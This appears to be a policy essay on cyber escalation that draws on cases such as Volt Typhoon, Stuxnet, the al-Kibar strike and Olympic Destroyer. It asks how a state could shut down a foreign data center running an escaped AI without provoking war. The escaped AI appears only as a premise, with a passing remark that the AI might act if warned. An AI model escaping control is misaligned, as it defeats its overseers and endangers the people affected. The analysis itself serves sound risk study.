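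A state that finds an intruder in its networks has to guess what the intruder wants. Buchanan expects its leaders to consider how far they trust the other state, how important the network is and how dangerous they consider intrusions in general. They may decide that the other state is only keeping its options open, or that an attack is coming, in which case they may try to strike first. He cites the alarm in the United States in the 1990s, when Russian hackers entered many unclassified American networks in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. The Russians were only spying, but a senior White House official called it reconnaissance before a war, and the deputy defense secretary told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyberwar.

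In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), other scholars questioned parts of the argument. Rebecca Slayton rejected the common belief that attackers generally have the advantage in computer networks, and thought the advantage depended on who was attacking whom. Nina Kollars suggested that victims might hold back because they couldn't tell whether a government was behind the hackers. That would protect A only while B was unsure who was responsible.

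### Access to stop an AI within minutes

Military planners can pick a few important targets and prepare for those, but A doesn't know where the next escaped AI will be running. To stop one within minutes, A would need access to many large data centers abroad, including some in friendly countries, and it would have to break in again whenever operators replaced equipment or changed passwords.

Operators would probably discover some of this access before any emergency. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that A has access to 20 foreign data centers, and that each operator has a 5% chance per year of finding it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody finds anything is 0.95^20, or about 36%, over one year and 0.95^60, or just under 5%, over three years. After the first discovery, other operators would know what to look for, and A might lose most of its access at once.

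B's officials would then have found a foreign intruder in the cooling controls of a building that houses their AI cluster and their defense ministry's payroll, even though no AI had escaped. They would reasonably call this prepositioning. A could say it was keeping the access for AI emergencies, but the access would be just as useful at the start of a war. Even if A's leaders were sincere, they could not promise that their successors would use it only for AI emergencies.

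If A waited for an emergency before breaking in, B would have nothing to find in the meantime, but A might be too late. The reconnaissance for Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, took months if not years, according to Buchanan. Faster hacking tools could shorten the preparation and weaken the case for standing access. A could also arrange for the host or a shared body to hold the means of shutting a cluster down, but then A could not act in secret.

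A successful takedown would also expose A's access. B would search its other networks for the same intruder, and might find that A was also inside its power grid. A might have been there only to spy, but B would know that A had just disabled one network and could disable the grid next.

### Russia's power grid

In June 2019, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid and other targets. The newspaper described the operation as partly a warning and partly preparation for a major conflict. The year before, Washington had publicly accused Russian government hackers of getting into American energy networks, so each country had reason to think the other had started the intrusions.

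According to a *Washington Post* report summarized by Defense One, the Obama administration responded to Russian interference in the 2016 election by putting code in sensitive Russian systems. The operation was "designed to be detected by Moscow" without causing much damage. An American official could see this as a deterrent, but Russian officials could see code that a later president might use to attack them, and could take countermeasures that threatened the United States.

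President Trump said the 2019 story was untrue and called it "a virtual act of treason". The *Times* had also reported that officials had been reluctant to brief him in detail. In response, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that cyberwar against Russia was a hypothetical possibility if American agencies were doing such things without telling their president. He added that Russia's agencies were already protecting its economy from constant foreign attacks. Russia is not publicly known to have retaliated for the reported implants.

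Peskov's comment may have been a debating point, but it suggests a problem for A. The other side has less reason to believe a president's assurance that a takedown is over if it doubts that the president knows what the hackers are doing.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the Western name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into American infrastructure. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft concluded in May 2023 with "medium confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

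By February 2024 the US government was more certain. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI, expressed "high confidence" that the group was prepositioning itself to disrupt infrastructure. The group had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and had been inside some networks for at least five years.

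The agencies inferred this because the hackers had chosen targets that didn't fit ordinary espionage and, once inside, did little except learn about the network and maintain their access. B's investigators could apply the same reasoning to A. A building's cooling controls contain few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder who stays in them for months probably wants to be able to turn the cooling off. CISA and its partners cited manipulating the air conditioning in server rooms as an example of what Volt Typhoon's access made possible.

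Even so, one campaign can fit more than one description. Bamber and Shelley, who work on a European database of cyber incidents, list Volt Typhoon's activity partly as data theft and call it a long-running espionage campaign. They also report the assessment that it was preparing for disruption in a war over Taiwan.

American officials have not changed their interpretation. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the intelligence agencies said that China can still pre-position for attacks on American infrastructure. They also predicted that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause significant but recoverable disruption to transportation (Lin 2026, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, a technology executive's testimony to a congressional commission). In April, CISA and agencies in the UK, Germany, Japan and other countries again named Volt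 Typhoon in a warning about networks of hijacked home and office devices (Bloomberg Government 2026, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*).

It is less clear how much access the group still has. Kristina Walter, an NSA official, told a conference that Volt Typhoon had been "not successful" at persisting in critical infrastructure, The Record reported. The telecommunications company Lumen gave a more worrying account in October 2026. Its researchers had notified hundreds of victims, including defense contractors and organizations in energy, water and aviation, according to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the victims also included Energy Department facilities and utilities. Both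 accounts could be right if the group loses access to particular victims but keeps finding new ones.

The United States has responded publicly but without force. In January 2024, FBI Director Christopher Wray said China was preparing to "destroy or degrade the civilian critical infrastructure that keeps us safe and prosperous", as quoted in WaterISAC's *CISA and FBI Release Joint Statement as Volt Typhoon's Botnet Resurfaces*. The FBI disrupted a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its activity. Lumen's researchers found that the group then relied more on another system, which it rebuilds every day.

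China denies the accusation, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans there took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan. If the report is right, the access had come to serve as a threat, whatever its original purpose. A host that finds A inside its data centers might likewise suspect that A intended the discovery as a threat.

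### China's National Time Service Center

China made a similar accusation on 19 October 2025, when its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which generates and broadcasts the country's standard time. According to the ministry, the NSA stole information from employees' phones in 2022, then attacked the center's internal networks in 2023 and 2024 and tried to get into a key timing system. The ministry claimed to have evidence but did not include it in its post, according to Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using 'special cyberattack weapons'* (2025).

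The timing system is a ground-based backup for satellite navigation. The ministry said the NSA wanted to preposition itself there to "disable and sabotage the system", The Record reported. Banks, power companies and telephone networks need accurate clocks, and the center also serves the defense sector. The ministry warned of failed payments, power cuts, paralyzed transportation and failed space launches, according to China Daily, a state newspaper.

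The ministry describes what looks like spying, followed by preparation for sabotage. This sequence is plausible because Buchanan describes reconnaissance as a normal first step toward an attack. But an agency that only wanted information about Chinese timekeeping might also have moved from phones to internal networks, and the ministry has not publicly shown how it ruled out this explanation.

The US embassy in Beijing did not address the accusation directly, but replied that China was the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks (Lee, 2025, *China accuses US of cyber breaches at national time centre*). Intelligence agencies have good reason not to discuss their operations, but the reply gave Chinese officials no information about what the Americans wanted.

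Ten months later, on 26 August 2026, American agencies published the FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), about a different group, which they linked to a company in Nanjing that does business with units of the Ministry of State Security. They also announced the seizure of the group's internet domains. When a reporter asked about this the next day, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian brought up the time center. He accused the United States of prepositioning for "potential large-scale destructive operations in the future" and said that it had never responded, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2026* (2026).

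Lin also called for dialogue between equals. Neither accusation led to a known attack, but suspicion has started to affect policy. The day before that press conference, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the American power grid, and one of the questions was about the declaration.

If A disabled a cluster in China, Chinese officials would therefore already have a term for what they found in the cooling controls. A would probably be tempted to say nothing about its access, as the Americans did, because any explanation would help China find the rest of that access.

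### Why an outage can look like a first strike

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 while American forces raided the city and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the lights had largely gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the most senior American military officer, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear the way for the aircraft. Neither explained how. *The New York Times* later reported, citing American officials, that a cyberattack had cut the power, which came back within minutes for most residents. American aircraft also bombed sites in and around Caracas, which could account for some of the outages. The public evidence that Americans cut the power is therefore strong, but the evidence that they did it by hacking comes mostly from unnamed officials.

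A defense ministry that has studied the raid will want to check its radar during a power outage. An ordinary fault would still be the more likely cause, but the ministry would have more reason to raise readiness if it had also found a foreign intruder in the grid's controls.

The danger is greater if the lost systems also have a nuclear role. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the overlap between nuclear and non-nuclear forces "entanglement", such as when both depend on the same satellites or communications. His main example in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) is the American early-warning system, which detects nuclear missiles but also helps defend against conventional ones, so an enemy in a conventional war would have good reasons to attack it.

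Acton describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. The victim might think the enemy was blinding it before a nuclear attack. It might fear losing its nuclear weapons and feel pressure to use them first. Or it might expect soon to lose the ability to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, for instance by destroying the enemy's missiles, and act while it still could. Acton also warns that a state could mistake computer espionage against these systems for a destructive attack.

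Most data centers have nothing to do with nuclear warning, and A would presumably avoid those that do if it could identify them. Losing an ordinary logistics or communications workload could still worry officials who didn't know what had caused the loss or what would fail next. But Acton's examples assume a conventional war is already under way. In peacetime, B would have more time to investigate and less reason to expect a nuclear attack.

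### What nuclear policies say about infrastructure

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and on nuclear forces, their command systems or warning systems. The 2022 review was less specific. It said that nuclear weapons also help deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", and called the bar for using them very high.

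Russia's policy, last revised in November 2024, is narrower on this point. It allows a nuclear response to an enemy's actions against critically important state or military facilities if disabling them would disrupt Russia's ability to respond with its nuclear forces. It does not specify bombs or missiles, so a cyberattack could qualify.

Disabling B's hospital, bank and payroll systems would not meet the Russian condition. It seems very unlikely to meet the American one either, since a single data center is a small part of a country's infrastructure. A takedown that disabled dozens of sites, or a site that supported nuclear command, would be harder to classify. Governments leave these conditions vague on purpose, because an enemy who knew the exact threshold could attack just below it. A would therefore have to judge how B's leaders understood their own policy.

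### The case that cyberattacks rarely escalate

Many scholars think all this overstates the danger. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations seldom lead to escalation and can sometimes help calm a crisis. Hackers often work in secret, so a victim can ignore an attack without looking weak. Their attacks usually do limited damage, and a victim that wants to reply in kind may not have access to a suitable target. The Lonergans cite the record of American rivalries with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as evidence.

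In the 2018 roundtable, Jon Lindsay made the related argument that leaders hesitate to use cyberattacks early in a crisis because such attacks seem provocative, and later prefer conventional weapons because they understand them better. As Nye and colleagues summarize his view, cyberspace can then be a place where states compete without fighting.

The three disclosures in this section support the Lonergans' argument. Russia, the United States and China each learned of, or claimed to have found, a rival inside important systems, and none is known to have responded with force. The accusations and worst-case interpretations that Buchanan's argument predicts have occurred, but so far the war has not. If B merely discovered A's access, it would most likely accuse A publicly, search for other intruders and perhaps carry out some intrusions of its own.

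The evidence is less reassuring about a takedown, because in all three cases the victim found access that nobody had yet used to cause an outage, whereas A would have used its access to cause one. B also could not pretend that nothing had happened once the hospital lost its records, and overheated chips might take months to replace. Having no cyber response ready might not restrain B either, since some players in that position in a CSIS war game considered moving troops.

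The historical record may also make cyberattacks look safer than they are. If leaders avoid the attacks they expect to be most provocative, as Lindsay's argument implies, then most of the attacks scholars can study are mild. Disabling a national AI cluster could be one of the attacks states have so far avoided.

The Lonergans' argument should therefore reassure A most if the takedown is small and reversible and relations with B are calm, but A could not choose when to act if an AI escaped.

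## Syria's reactor and Iran's enrichment plant: secrecy, face-saving and retaliation

The Lonergans argue that a government can ignore a secret attack without looking weak. Three attacks on nuclear programs in Syria and Iran give some idea of when that is true. Each disabled something the victim's leaders valued highly, but the public learned who was responsible much sooner after some attacks than others.

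### Al-Kibar, 2007

In March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a Vienna residence and copied files from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief. The files included about three dozen photographs of a secret reactor at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, with North Korean workers at the site. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials to reconstruct what happened next. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted to destroy the reactor before it started up, because bombing it later could contaminate the Euphrates. President George W. Bush preferred to send Syria an ultimatum, but Olmert feared that Syria would stall until the reactor was running.

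Israeli officials thought Syria was less likely to retaliate if the attack drew little attention. Psychologists who had profiled President Bashar al-Assad for years advised against claiming it publicly. Silence would leave him a "zone of denial", in which he could pretend that nothing important had happened. He had good reason to do so, since he had hidden the reactor from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Soon after midnight on 6 September, Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor building and killed at least ten workers.

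Assad knew immediately that Israel had destroyed his reactor. The next day, Syria's state news agency said that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some ammunition on deserted land without doing damage. Three weeks later, Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. He said Syria had the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Meanwhile, his ambassador to the UN insisted that Israel had bombed nothing. Andrew Tabler, an American analyst who was in Damascus at the time, recalled that Syrians believed their government.

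Israel helped Assad keep up the story. It asked the leaders of Egypt and Jordan not to comment, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians, who were close to Assad. In Washington, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who was negotiating with North Korea, argued successfully for silence. American officials briefed Congress in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike, and Syria still did not openly retaliate. Israel first acknowledged the bombing in March 2018 (WGBH, 2018). On 1 September 2026, after Syria's new government had opened its records and sites, the IAEA confirmed that the building had been a reactor (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*).

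Israel's silence after bombing Syria's reactor may have done less to prevent retaliation than Israeli officials believe. Assad had already avoided fighting Israel during its 2006 war with Hezbollah, his ally in Lebanon. When Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, it released photographs and let the pilots give interviews, according to a passage by the journalist Seymour Hersh reproduced by the Foreign Policy Association. Iraq, which was fighting a war with Iran, did not bomb Israel in return. A weak or distracted state may hold back whether or not the attacker publicizes the strike.

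### Stuxnet

Iran did not realize at first that it was under attack. Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel developed, took over the motors of centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin fast to concentrate the form of uranium used in reactors and bombs. The malware could raise their speed from about 1,064 turns per second toward 1,410, close to the point where the rotor flies apart. After 15 minutes it restored the normal speed, waited about 27 days and then slowed them for 50 minutes. Meanwhile, the control room displayed old, normal-looking readings, and the plant's managers blamed human error, according to Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*.

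In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those it had installed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) concluded that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out others, such as badly made parts.

Outside researchers found the malware and published analyses of it in 2010. On 23 November that year, the head of Iran's atomic agency said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but that his staff had stopped it before it did any harm. Six days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that "enemies" had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, though the government still played down the damage to the plant. That same day, assassins killed one of Iran's leading nuclear scientists and seriously injured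 another, as Zetter (2010) reported in *Iran: Computer Malware Sabotaged Uranium Centrifuges*.

The attacks most likely to have been Iran's retaliation came much later. In June 2012, *The New York Times* published details of the American and Israeli operation. In August, Iranian malware destroyed data at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and by September Iranian hackers were flooding American banks' websites with traffic, according to a timeline by Anderson and Sadjadpour. According to The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), a secret NSA document from April 2013 described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear sector. The agency based this on intercepted communications.

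The sequence suggests that Iran could tolerate sabotage it was able to play down, but retaliated once American officials described the operation to a newspaper. But there are other explanations. The attack on Aramco may have been a response to malware that had hit Iran's oil industry in much the same way in April 2012. American sanctions may also have provoked the attacks on the banks. And Iran may have needed two years to build up its hacking forces.

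### The Natanz blackout of 2021

On 11 April 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. A spokesman for Iran's atomic agency first called it an "accident" and later confirmed an explosion, according to Janes' *Power failure disrupts Iranian uranium enrichment activity at Natanz, sabotage suspected*. The agency's head soon spoke of "nuclear terrorism". By the next day, Iran had blamed Israel and promised revenge, according to DW's *Iran blames Israel for 'sabotage' at Natanz nuclear site* (2021).

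Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif was slightly more careful. In a letter to the UN secretary-general, which The Iran Primer (2021) published in full, he said Iran would withhold final judgment until it had investigated. But he added that Israeli officials had threatened such operations for months and that Israeli media were boasting about this one.

On 13 April, two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would install 1,000 more centrifuges at Natanz and enrich uranium to 60%. Its 2015 agreement with major powers had capped enrichment at 3.67%, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. "What you did was nuclear terrorism. What we do is legal," President Hassan Rouhani told Israel in televised remarks quoted by Yerepouni News.

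Rouhani called the 60% enrichment a response to the sabotage, and the timing makes that believable. But Iran had been expanding its program since the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and it was a week into talks about restoring the agreement. In his letter, Zarif also offered to halt the expansion if the United States lifted its sanctions. Iran may therefore have already had the plan ready and used the sabotage as an opportunity to improve its bargaining position. The announcement also gave angry Iranians a visible response without an open attack on Israel.

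| | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Stuxnet | Natanz, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leaders knew | The attacker and the reason, immediately | At first, only that centrifuges were breaking | Sabotage, and a likely culprit within a day |
| What they told the public | Israel had hit nothing important | Staff had stopped a virus; later, "limited" problems | An accident, then terrorism |
| What they did | Cleared away the evidence; no open retaliation | Replaced the centrifuges; later, probably, cyberattacks | Announced 60% enrichment |
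| How long it took | Less than nine months to clear the site | More than two years from the damage to the cyberattacks | Two days |

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson explains why a victim might help hide what an enemy has done. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fight in the air war against the United States and its allies. American intelligence soon found out, but the US government kept quiet.

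Carson argues that both governments feared a much larger war, which might start because angry citizens and politicians demanded retaliation or because either government misjudged how far the other meant to go. Secrecy reduces the first danger because fewer people know what happened. It reduces the second because a state that hides its role appears to want a limited conflict. Carson calls this cooperation "collusion", although it is mostly tacit, as a review in Lawfare points out. Even an "open secret", which the press has reported but no government will confirm, can help keep a conflict limited.

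Carson's cases are secret interventions in wars that had already begun, so they are not closely comparable to an unexpected outage in peacetime. His theory correctly predicted both the outcome and the process in 12 of 16 interventions, according to John Schuessler, a reviewer in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020). Schuessler suspected that the theory worked because the major powers could accept losing these wars, and he did not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Similarly, B's leaders might help to cover up the loss of a cluster they could replace, but they probably would not do so for one they expected to decide the AI race.

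Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, pointed out that secrecy can hurt the leader who relies on it. People who don't know about a secret response may think the leader is doing nothing, and they may feel deceived if they find out. This worries elected leaders more than autocrats. Assad could tell Syrians almost anything, but a prime minister who blamed a broken chiller for the outage in B might later have to explain that claim to parliament.

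### How a leader runs out of choices

Once the public knows about an attack, opponents can criticize the leader for doing nothing. The leader's own words can also make restraint harder, because a government that has called an outage terrorism cannot easily treat it as a technical dispute later.

Earlier promises can also make restraint harder. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage leaders suffer at home when they make a public threat and fail to carry it out. Assad limited this damage by claiming a right to retaliate without saying when or how. Iran promised revenge in 2021, then quickly announced something it could describe as a response. If B's prime minister had said in an election campaign that any attack on critical national infrastructure would bring an equal response, the prime minister would find it difficult to do less after a hospital had lost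 its patient records.

A should therefore try to reach B's leaders before those leaders describe the outage in public. Iran first called the 2021 incident at its enrichment plant an "accident", and for a few hours its leaders could have kept to that account. If A calls at six in the morning, B's prime minister can still decide what to say at nine, but by noon may have promised to punish whoever caused the outage.

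### Silence, a private call or a public claim

Israel did not need to explain itself in 2007 because Assad already knew why it had bombed the building. If A says nothing, B's leaders can only guess why it disabled their data center. Syria could not easily rebuild its reactor, but B's engineers might repair the cooling and restart the AI from a saved copy because they don't know it is dangerous.

*Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) explains when attackers tend to identify themselves. Hackers nearly always have to work in secret until an operation is over, because a warned victim would fix the weakness. Afterward, they can stay silent or deny the operation, tell the victim privately, or claim it in public. They are most likely to claim it when they want the victim to do something. Stealing information or breaking machines doesn't require the victim's cooperation,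 so spies and saboteurs usually gain nothing by identifying themselves.

An emergency takedown does require cooperation, because A needs B to keep the AI switched off, preserve the evidence and search for other copies. A saboteur would have less reason to call B, so a call from A would be slightly reassuring in itself. But a saboteur that expected B to identify it anyway might call with a false story about an escaped AI.

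By claiming the operation publicly, A would explain its reasons to B's citizens and to any other government whose companies or data were in the building. Operators elsewhere would also know to look for copies. However, A would be telling the world that it had broken into B's infrastructure, and B's leaders would have to respond in front of their voters. The 2021 reports were even worse for Iran's leaders, because they named a culprit without any reassurance about what it would do next.

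Poznansky and Perkoski see advantages in an attacker privately acknowledging its role. The victim learns who is responsible and what the attacker wants, but can tell the public that it doesn't know, and so can give in without facing pressure to retaliate. It is hard to say how often this has worked because, as they point out, outsiders can't distinguish a victim that doesn't know the attacker from one that is pretending not to know. Successes may never become public, while failures such as leaks do.

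Millions of people would notice the outage in B, but they would not see its cause. B's government could truthfully say that the cooling had failed, as it had in Singapore in 2023. The main risk to the secret would come from people who knew more, such as the building's engineers, the cloud provider and the investigators they hired. In the EU, the operator's first report to the authorities would also mention any suspicion of a malicious act. Outside researchers may also find and publish the code, as happened with Stuxnet.

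Officials in A could also give the secret away. American officials eventually talked to reporters about Stuxnet. Before the al-Kibar strike, Israeli ministers signed secrecy pledges. Afterward, military censors blocked news reports that tied the government to the attack, according to the Arms Control Association. Most democracies have no such censors in peacetime.

A private call would therefore probably keep the secret for days or weeks, not years. That could still help, because B's leaders would decide in the first few days whether to raise their forces' readiness or retaliate. Syria did not openly retaliate after the Americans revealed the facts in 2008, although this may have been because it was weak rather than because of the delay.

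The secret would be much harder to justify if patients had died. B's government would be hiding from their families that another state had caused the failure, and when the truth came out, people would be angry with both governments. Secrecy could also put other countries at risk if copies of the AI had spread. A and B could publish technical details to help operators find the copies, and still not say who had stopped the first one. But a warning about an escaped AI, issued just after a cluster had failed, would lead reporters to ask whether someone had disabled the cluster to stop the AI.

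A would probably do best to call B's leaders privately as soon as possible and agree on a public explanation within days. B's leaders could then say they had been informed and were dealing with the danger, which would be less humiliating than learning about it from the press. This would work only if they believed A, and a phone call alone is weak evidence. Telling them before the takedown would spare them more embarrassment, but it might give the AI, or officials who wanted to protect it, time to act.

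### Speeding up after sabotage

Sabotage did not stop Iran's program from growing. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, a period that included the Stuxnet attack. Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the malware may even have benefited Iran on balance.

The 60% enrichment that Iran announced in 2021 had more serious consequences. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, by the IAEA's estimate. Enriched further, it would be enough for ten nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and attackers hit nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026. As of mid-November, Iran had not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025 or visit another enrichment plant it had declared that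 year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

A state that lost an AI cluster might also order a bigger one, treat the project as a matter of national pride and refuse to let foreigners see it. If its engineers then rushed, another escape would become more likely, and the secrecy would make it harder for A to notice.

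B would also keep most of what it had learned. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned in a news story carried by UNB that Iran would gain knowledge from enriching to 60% that "cannot be reversed". If overheating destroyed a cluster's chips, the engineers would still have their experience and perhaps the saved copies of their models.

B's ability to speed up would depend partly on where it got its chips. Syria had relied on North Korea to build its reactor and is not known to have built another, while Iran could make its own centrifuges. A host that makes advanced chips, or can easily buy them, could speed up as Iran did. A host under sanctions, such as Russia, might want to do the same but have to wait years for the hardware.

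The comparison with Iran may be too pessimistic in one respect. Israel wanted to set back Iran's whole enrichment program, and Iran's leaders knew it, so enriching more was an obvious way to defy Israel. A might object only to one runaway system, not to the rest of B's AI program. If B's leaders believed this, they would have less reason to speed it up. A could offer to pay for replacement chips, whereas Israel could never have offered to pay for new centrifuges.

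## Outages blamed on the wrong party, from Solar Sunrise to 2026

Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2021 quickly identified the country that had attacked them. Other governments have suspected an enemy when the real cause was teenagers, a third country or a faulty update, and state B could make the same mistake.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

On 1 February 1998, intruders began breaking into unclassified US military computers. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise. By late February the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised systems, according to declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2023). The United States was then preparing to attack Iraq, which had barred UN weapons inspectors from several sites. By 6 February, about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier were on their way to the Persian Gulf.

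The investigators traced some of the traffic to Emirnet, an internet provider in the UAE and one of the few gateways into Iraq. Early in the search, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told President Bill Clinton that the attacks might be the first shots of a real cyberwar, perhaps by Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. Hamre recalled in DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* that after about a week he thought ordinary hackers were more likely, but the overseas connection kept him unsure. On 25 February, agents searched the homes of two 16-year-olds in California, who confessed. An Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, had been guiding them. Israeli police put him under house arrest in March, and one official told CBS News that Tenenbaum had acted out of curiosity and ego.

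The Emirnet connection was weak evidence against Iraq, because hackers routinely pass through other people's machines. The same intruders had also gone through Harvard, which nobody suspected. But the case against Iraq had looked strong for other reasons. Iraq had a motive, the timing fitted, and the intruders had reached logistics and accounting systems that the military needed to send troops abroad. The Pentagon had also held an exercise about much the same kind of attack less than a year earlier, so officials already had an explanation in mind.

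The United States did not bomb Iraq that month. On 23 February, the UN secretary-general reached an agreement with Baghdad on inspections, two days before the FBI searched the teenagers' homes. If the talks had failed a week earlier, Clinton might have had to decide whether to order air strikes while Iraq was still a suspect in the hacking.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

Unlike the Solar Sunrise teenagers, the people who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea tried to frame someone else. Their malware, Olympic Destroyer, paralyzed computer systems and shut down display monitors shortly before the opening ceremony on 9 February. It also hit two ski resort hotels and the French IT company Atos, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

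SecurityWeek reported that some analysts soon found similarities to the code of the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea, while the security firm Intezer found links to China. Five days after the ceremony, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that such conflicting clues might be a deliberate deception. Similar code is also poor evidence of who was responsible because, as Cisco Talos pointed out, unrelated hackers can take it from the same source.

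The best evidence against North Korea was a "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file to record which tools built it. The header in the malware's file-erasing component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware. Igor Soumenkov, a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky, noticed that it did not match the rest of the file. His colleagues concluded on Securelist, the company's research site, that someone had deliberately copied it. Kaspersky announced this in *The Olympic False Flag* on 9 March 2018, four weeks after the attack.

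Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk was certain that the fingerprint was fake but did not know who had planted it, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. American officials had told *The Washington Post* in late February that Russian military intelligence was responsible, and the US Justice Department charged Russian officers in October 2020.

A third country could frame state A in the same way, by overheating state B's cluster and leaving copies of A's hacking tools behind. B would have good reason to blame A, especially if strategists in A had been writing about sabotage. A would deny it, but B would expect a guilty government to deny it too.

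### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At about half past twelve on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The next day a Spanish judge, José Luis Calama, opened an inquiry into possible cyberterrorism, though he acknowledged that nobody yet knew the cause. According to Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack* (2025), the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ruled out a cyberattack the same day, but Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said the government had not.

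These statements are less contradictory than they sound. Red Eléctrica could check its own control systems within a day, but many other companies generate and distribute Spain's electricity. Even in mid-May, the energy minister's assurance covered only the operator. PV Tech's *Spanish Minister rules out cyberattack as reason for April's blackout* (2025) reports that she told parliament there was no evidence that Red Eléctrica had been the target of a cyberattack.

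A full explanation took much longer, almost 11 months. Six months after the blackout, a European expert panel was still waiting for data from several Spanish companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Calama closed his inquiry in January 2026 after finding not even minimal signs of terrorist sabotage (Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026)). The panel finished in March and blamed a combination of oscillations, poor voltage control and power plants that disconnected one after another, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators that published the findings.

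Spain's leaders were not preparing for a war, so they could wait, and they did not publicly accuse any country. If the same blackout had happened during a military crisis, a prime minister would have been under pressure to explain it within hours, even though its cause would have remained unclear for months.

### A week of outages in November 2026

Seven large American organizations had computer problems between 11 and 17 November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), reports that Microsoft found a "latent defect" in a network fix, JPMorgan Chase found a software bug and Apple found a faulty internal update. United Airlines and Marriott also had technical problems. Flights across the country stopped for more than four hours because cable work at a site in Arkansas had flooded an aviation network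 with data, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

The problem at the National Security Agency was the most alarming because it affected an internal network for classified communications. The agency called it a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the same day that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched a security flaw.

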